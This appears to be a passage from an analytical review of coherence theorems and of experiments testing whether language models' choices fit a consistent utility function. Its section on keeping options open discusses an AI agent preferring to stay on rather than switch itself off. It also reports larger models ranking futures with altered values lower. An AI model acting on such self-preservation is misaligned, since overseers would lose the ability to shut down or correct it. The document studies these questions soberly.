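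This requirement is weak. If we add a durian and the trader always swaps it for an apple, her policy meets the requirement, because it is optimal if a durian is worth 0 and the other three fruits are worth 1. Yet she still shows no preference among those three.

The proof also requires that nothing before the final time earns a reward. If we may add rewards of any size at earlier times, we can make each one large enough to outweigh all later ones, so any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. One can produce any field by arranging charges, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. In their view, coherence is informative about behaviour that is far from what the agent cares about, such as what a trader does in the morning to have an apple at night.

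The theorem extends to policies that are close to optimal. It doesn't cover agents that are uncertain about the current state, and Wentworth and Lorell say the proof fails completely for them. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected, much as Byrnes did to Yudkowsky, that we still need a reason to expect a superintelligent system to have values of this restricted kind.

### Keeping options open

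An agent can usually get more of what it wants by keeping its options open, which is one reason to expect danger. The AI researcher Alex Turner studied this tendency and found that it depends on what the agent's utility function ranks.

For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it chooses one of two pictures to display at each of the next two steps, so it can produce four sequences of pictures. If it switches itself off, the screen stays blank, which we count as a fifth sequence. If we assign utilities to the five sequences at random, the chance that the best one requires staying on is 4/5. With ten steps instead of two, the chance is 1,024/1,025.

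But suppose the utility function ranks records of both what appears and what the agent does. After switching off, the agent can still press either of two dead buttons at each step. The presses don't affect the world, but each sequence of them leaves a different record. There are now four possible histories after switching off and four after staying on, so staying on no longer gives the agent more options. If we assign utilities at random, the chance that the best history requires staying on is only 1/2.

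These fractions aren't the probabilities that a real system would resist being switched off, because designers don't choose objectives at random. They usually pick ones based on a simple rule, such as points in a game, and training may produce other kinds of goals. But the comparison shows that the prediction needs an assumption about what AI systems value, as well as the assumption that they maximise something.

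### How far a goal predicts behaviour

Some researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a policy is rather than assume that it is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does.

They first choose a utility function. For each level of success that an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's behaviour, and compare it with a guess that treats all actions as equally likely:

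score = average of ln(probability the policy gave to the agent's action) − ln(1/number of actions).

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the utility function, and it is 0 for anything the agent can't affect.

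A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this mouse a negative score instead. As it stands, the measure shows how strongly the mouse's movements depend on the cheese, but not whether the mouse is good at getting cheese or at avoiding it.

The measure becomes trivial if utility may depend on the agent's own actions. Suppose the twitching robot has ten possible actions, one of which would knock over a cup, and it always twitches. A utility function that gives a point for each twitch predicts every action perfectly, so the robot gets the highest possible score, ln 10, or 2.30 per step. Any deterministic policy with ten actions can get the same score, however pointless it is. Utility over whole histories gives the same result, because histories include actions. The hypothesis that the robot is trying to keep the cup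 upright rules out only one action in ten, so it gives a score of ln 10 − ln 9, or 0.11 per step.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals that concern something other than the agent's actions. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. But a system's score may be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable that the system's goal depends on. The score can also change when the environment does, and computing it may be impractical for large systems. They tested the measure only in a small grid world. There, optimal policies got lower scores for reaching the goal when the goal area was larger, since reaching a large area is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

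Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't require us to pick a goal. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from drawing a policy at random. Another version draws rewards that are zero in most places, which should favour policies that look further ahead. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the best sign that a policy had been optimised for a reward was that it seldom stayed in the same state, which fits Turner's work on keeping options open.

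Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies with feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others with feedback on every token. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even after training on a different set of mathematics problems. This doesn't show that the first kind is more goal-directed, because that depends on whether feedback on one token is really like a reward that is zero in most places.

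A cruder measure, which doesn't involve goals, is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. *Math for AI safety* reports that, as of May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours, and that this time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An agent needs some persistence to finish such tasks, but we can't infer from this what else it would pursue, or whether its choices on different tasks fit a single utility function.

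## Language models whose choices shift with time and wording

Language models are programs that learn to continue text, and developers train most of them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fit a single utility function. Here, "prefers" refers to a model's choice behaviour.

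### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They presented the model with two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. They repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because models often favour one letter. They used the proportion of answers for each outcome as the probability that the model chooses it.

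They treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and likewise for y, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the size of the gap into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the answers, and the researchers then test them on choices they left out of the fit.

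The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and cycles were rarer. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes contained a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25% of such groups, because two of the eight possible results of three pairwise choices are cycles. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

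Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Seven versions of the same statement

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They ask whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

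The researchers took statements from the earlier study and had a language model turn each into a ladder by writing three worse and three better versions that changed one feature in small steps. Another model checked the order of the steps, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed. The researchers then had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking 20 times per pair and swapping the options half the time. As the steps improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same outside statement.

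Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting a model twice if it was tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer. On average, 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a model not trained as an assistant to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when asked to compare two steps from the same sequence directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So the failures can't just mean that the models disagreed about which steps were better.

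This test is stricter than transitivity. Suppose a model chooses the fourth step over an outside statement 95% of the time and the fifth step 90% of the time. The sequence fails, but the preferences don't form a cycle, because the model usually prefers both steps to the statement. They would form a cycle if the second figure were 40%. A sequence also has six chances to fail. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a fall, about 60% of sequences would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues report. But they add that most choices were nearly unanimous one way or the other, so some of the falls may be complete reversals.

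Larger models did not do consistently better. These are the percentages of sequences that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The models also did much better on statements about life and species than on statements about religion. There were only four ladders on life and species and one on religion, so the difference may reflect those five ladders more than the topics.

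### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that says it prefers a kayak doesn't have to act on that preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by making them start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between questions to answer, most of them real questions from Quora. In another, they chose between professional tasks from a set called GDPval.

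On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate. But some models were strongly biased towards options in one position. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first-listed professional task by 257 to 1 when it otherwise found the two tasks equally attractive. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position biases on the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. With a similar exclusion, the correlation for the professional tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

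The three studies mainly disagree about the effect of model size. A model can have few cycles among 500 very different outcomes and still make many small reversals on a ladder, since ranking a kayak against an asteroid strike is easier than giving slightly different versions of one statement consistent odds against a third option. Mazeika and colleagues also tested a wide range of models, including very weak ones, while the small models in the GPT-5.4 family are recent and fairly capable. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on the outputs of larger ones. If so, comparing small and large models no longer isolates the effect of size.

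### Portfolios and gambles

Two other groups tested the axioms more directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of financial portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. For models whose internal scores are public, the researchers could get the exact probability of each answer.

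The models nearly always ranked portfolios transitively, and preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. They also passed the continuity test, in which a gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one should bring the model to a point of indifference along the way. They did worst on two other tests:

- *Label invariance.* If A and B are the same portfolio, the model should choose each half the time. The score is 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities, divided by their sum. A model that picks A 70% of the time scores 0.6.
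- *Irrelevant alternatives.* Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds between them. If it changes them from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, the model scores 0.5.

A model can fail both tests and still rank every portfolio transitively. Buchanan and Foster count one portfolio as preferred to another if the model is even slightly more likely to choose it, so a bias can change the ranking only when the model is close to indifferent between the two.

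In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues say that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, which sounds very different from the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found. This may be partly because portfolios described by two numbers are unusually easy to rank. Some questions in *Sparks of Rationality* did not specify a goal, so the models had to supply their own.

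To test completeness, Buchanan and Foster check whether the model answers with one of the offered letters, while Mazeika and colleagues look at how decisively it chooses. Neither method would detect that someone, like Sartre's student, had no overall ranking.

### Deadlines and delays

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model answered 960 questions, which differed in the larger sum, the order of the options, the labels, the description of the situation and the horizon, or the date by which the results would matter. There were eight descriptions and ten horizons, one of which gave no date.

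With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always chose it. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose it only 24% of the time. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose it 50% of the time, but this reflects the order of the options rather than indifference between them. When the researchers swapped the order, the model never chose the same option with a two-year horizon, and did so only 6% of the time with a one- or five-year horizon.

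Order could also create a false impression of moderation when there was no horizon. These are the percentages of answers that favoured the ten-year payment:

| Model | Six-month payment listed first | Ten-year payment listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |

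From the averages alone, Haiku and Sonnet seem to have a mild preference for waiting. In fact, they mostly chose whichever payment came second.

Changing the labels from a and b to x and y mattered less. At horizons of six months or ten years, most models gave nearly the same answers with either pair of labels, though several families were less stable between one and five years. Depending on how the situation was described, the share of times some models chose the ten-year payment differed by more than 20 percentage points, while other models barely changed.

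Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models were working out which payment would arrive in time. These models almost never chose the later payment when the horizon was under ten years and almost always chose it when the horizon was exactly ten, which suggests a fixed cutoff. But the later payment arrives in exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten. Moving the payment to year eight would distinguish the two explanations, because a model with a fixed ten-year cutoff would still refuse it when the horizon was nine years, even though it would arrive in time.

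How patient a model seems also depends on how it is asked. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, Qwen3-4B appeared to value $100 in thirty days at about $93, compared with about $72 for people. The researchers then raised or lowered the later payment in each question until the model switched. The median switching point implied that it valued the same $100 at only about $65. When they asked it to reason in writing first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today.

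### Asking again when the day comes

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and a constant discount rate poorly. The researchers infer that models with such curves give considerable weight to the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape alone. The chooser with the 0.25 formula also discounts hyperbolically, yet gives very little weight to a payment a month away.

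We also can't infer that GPT-4o would abandon a plan as the date approached. Halevy's experiment showed that people who give non-stationary answers on a single day may still stick to their choices. The deadline questions don't test this, because they vary the date by which money must arrive rather than the date on which the model chooses.

To test whether a model keeps to a plan, one could tell it that today is 1 March and ask it to choose between $100 on 31 March and $110 on 1 April, then tell it that today is 31 March and ask about the same two payments. Nothing else in the question should change. Unlike with Halevy's students, an experimenter can start afresh with a model each time and control everything it reads. She could also run a version that includes the model's first answer. If the model kept to the plan only in that version, the reason might be a tendency to agree with its earlier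 words rather than a ranking of the payments that stayed the same on both dates.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Like Parfit's nobleman, the larger models tended to rank these futures lower the more severe the reversal was. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean the models actively resist changes to their values.

### When the first option wins

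All these experimenters had to decide in advance what counts as the same outcome. To see how much this matters, imagine a model that always picks the first option, whatever it is. The same behaviour gets very different results in the different tests:

| How the researchers treat the answers | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Ask about each pair once, in random order, as Wang and colleagues did | A quarter of the groups of three are cycles |
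| Ask in both orders and average, as Mazeika and colleagues did to fit utilities | It is indifferent between everything |
| Count how often the answer survives a change of order, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did | It never does |
| Compare ladder steps with outside statements in both orders, as Ajayi and colleagues did | Every sequence passes, because it chooses every step half the time |
| Treat "first on the list" as part of the outcome | It has a consistent ranking |

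In these experiments the order was random or the researchers used both orders, so position carried no information about the options. It is hard to see how position could be a justifier in Broome's sense here. Position can be a reason in ordinary life, as when a waiter lists the best dish first or a clerk serves the first person in the queue because she has waited longest.

A strict behaviourist could still count position as part of the outcome. The resulting utility function would be short and would predict the imaginary model's answers perfectly. A preference for simple utility functions therefore doesn't exclude it, just as it didn't exclude the function that assigns one point per twitch.

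Other choices provide better evidence. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. But it chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. So position seems to decide only close cases. The researchers interpret giving the same letter in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick one. Their fitted utilities predicted new choices better when they averaged over both orders, which supports this interpretation.

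GPT-4o might be indifferent between $3,000 and the car, or its preferences might be incomplete. If it valued the two exactly equally, an extra $100 should be enough to make it take the money. If it kept answering "A" over a wide range of prices, it would look more like the person who can't put an exact value on her mug, and its preferences would then be incomplete.

This explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.3 70B, whose bias could outweigh large differences between tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned before choosing had smaller biases. On the professional tasks, their average bias corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of one position, compared with 11 to 1 for models that didn't reason. If models cared about position, we would not expect the bias to shrink so much when they had more opportunity to consider the options, so most of the bias is probably noise.

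Wang and colleagues keep the strongly biased models in their main result because they consider cycles caused by position "incoherent either way". That is fair if we want to know whether we can rely on a model, since a dealer who controls the order of the options could exploit it. But if we want to know whether the model ranks the tasks themselves consistently, we should remove the effect of position first.

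### Wording, moods and roles

Changes of wording are harder to classify. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added spelling mistakes, changed the labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. Close choices could still flip despite a high correlation over hundreds of outcomes, and since the versions meant the same thing, it would be reasonable to count any such flips as violations.

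The eight situations in the deadline study are not equivalent. Some describe a person choosing alone, others describe a committee or the head of a household, and one emphasises long-term thinking. A committee may have good reason to be more patient than an individual, and an assistant can learn what its user wants from a request to think long-term. If we counted every change of answer across these situations as a violation, we would penalise models for responding to relevant differences.

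By contrast, the third portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test probably gives the models no reason to change their choice between the original two. A diner can learn something about the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu, but the models already knew the return and risk of both original portfolios. If we described each portfolio by the others on offer, as Herb did with his Fiat shares, the violations would disappear, but we could no longer predict anything about choices from the next menu.

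A model's choices can also depend on the role researchers give it. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z in one role, and reverses this ranking in another. If we ask it to compare x with y and y with z in the first role, but x with z in the second, its combined answers form a cycle even though it is consistent within each role. It makes more sense to fit a separate utility function for each role and count the violations within that role.

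How we judge a change of role also depends on what the model is for. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how much a model's patience changes between prompts that favour the future and prompts that favour the present. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but adapted only partly to who the person was or where they lived. Mazyaki and colleagues want assistants to adapt more, since users have different goals. A large change can therefore be a success in an assistant, but it would be a sign that an agent supposed to have its own attitude to time has none.

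Tak and colleagues apply a similar distinction to emotions. Fear might make a model's choices inconsistent, or it might replace one consistent set of preferences with another. The researchers induced emotions by describing them in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity directly. Both methods modestly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions reduced it more, so some of the effect was inconsistency. But preferences also changed. When the prompt described fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. An agent that always takes the sure payment can satisfy transitivity, so pooling its answers with those of the calm model would overcount violations.

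One way to try to settle such cases is to ask the model for its reasons, as Dietrich and List suggest doing with people. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, played a person being treated for heroin addiction. It chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, and wrote that waiting might help with impulse control. This could be a real difference between the options for someone who values practice at resisting temptation.

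But these explanations are weak evidence. In the same role, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched when the later payment rose to $925. It gave nearly identical reasons both times, all of which favored taking the money today. In another case it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait. A reason given for both answers can't explain why the model chose one over the other. A better test is to vary the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes.

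### When a change of date should change the answer

A deadline passes that test easily, because it determines whether the money arrives in time to be useful. GPT-5.4 usually chose the ten-year payment when there was no deadline and nearly always chose the six-month payment when the deadline was between one and five years. If we describe the outcomes only by sum and delay, we find a reversal in close to 88% of matching questions. If we also include whether the money arrives by the deadline, almost all of these reversals disappear.

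Including the deadline also creates violations where there seemed to be none. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 97% to 99% of the time when there was no deadline, and still usually chose it when it would arrive too late. This makes it the more consistent of the two models under the coarse description, but under the finer one it is making a mistake, provided that the deadline is part of its goal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues assume it is, since the question states the deadline. A model whose goal was to get the money whenever it came would be disobeying the instructions, but its preferences would be consistent.

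A language model whose choice depends on the date of asking can violate time consistency without violating any of the four axioms. For example, it might plan at the start of March to wait for the $110 on 1 April, but take the $100 when 31 March comes. If it learned in the meantime that its user's rent was due on 31 March, the switch would not violate time consistency either.
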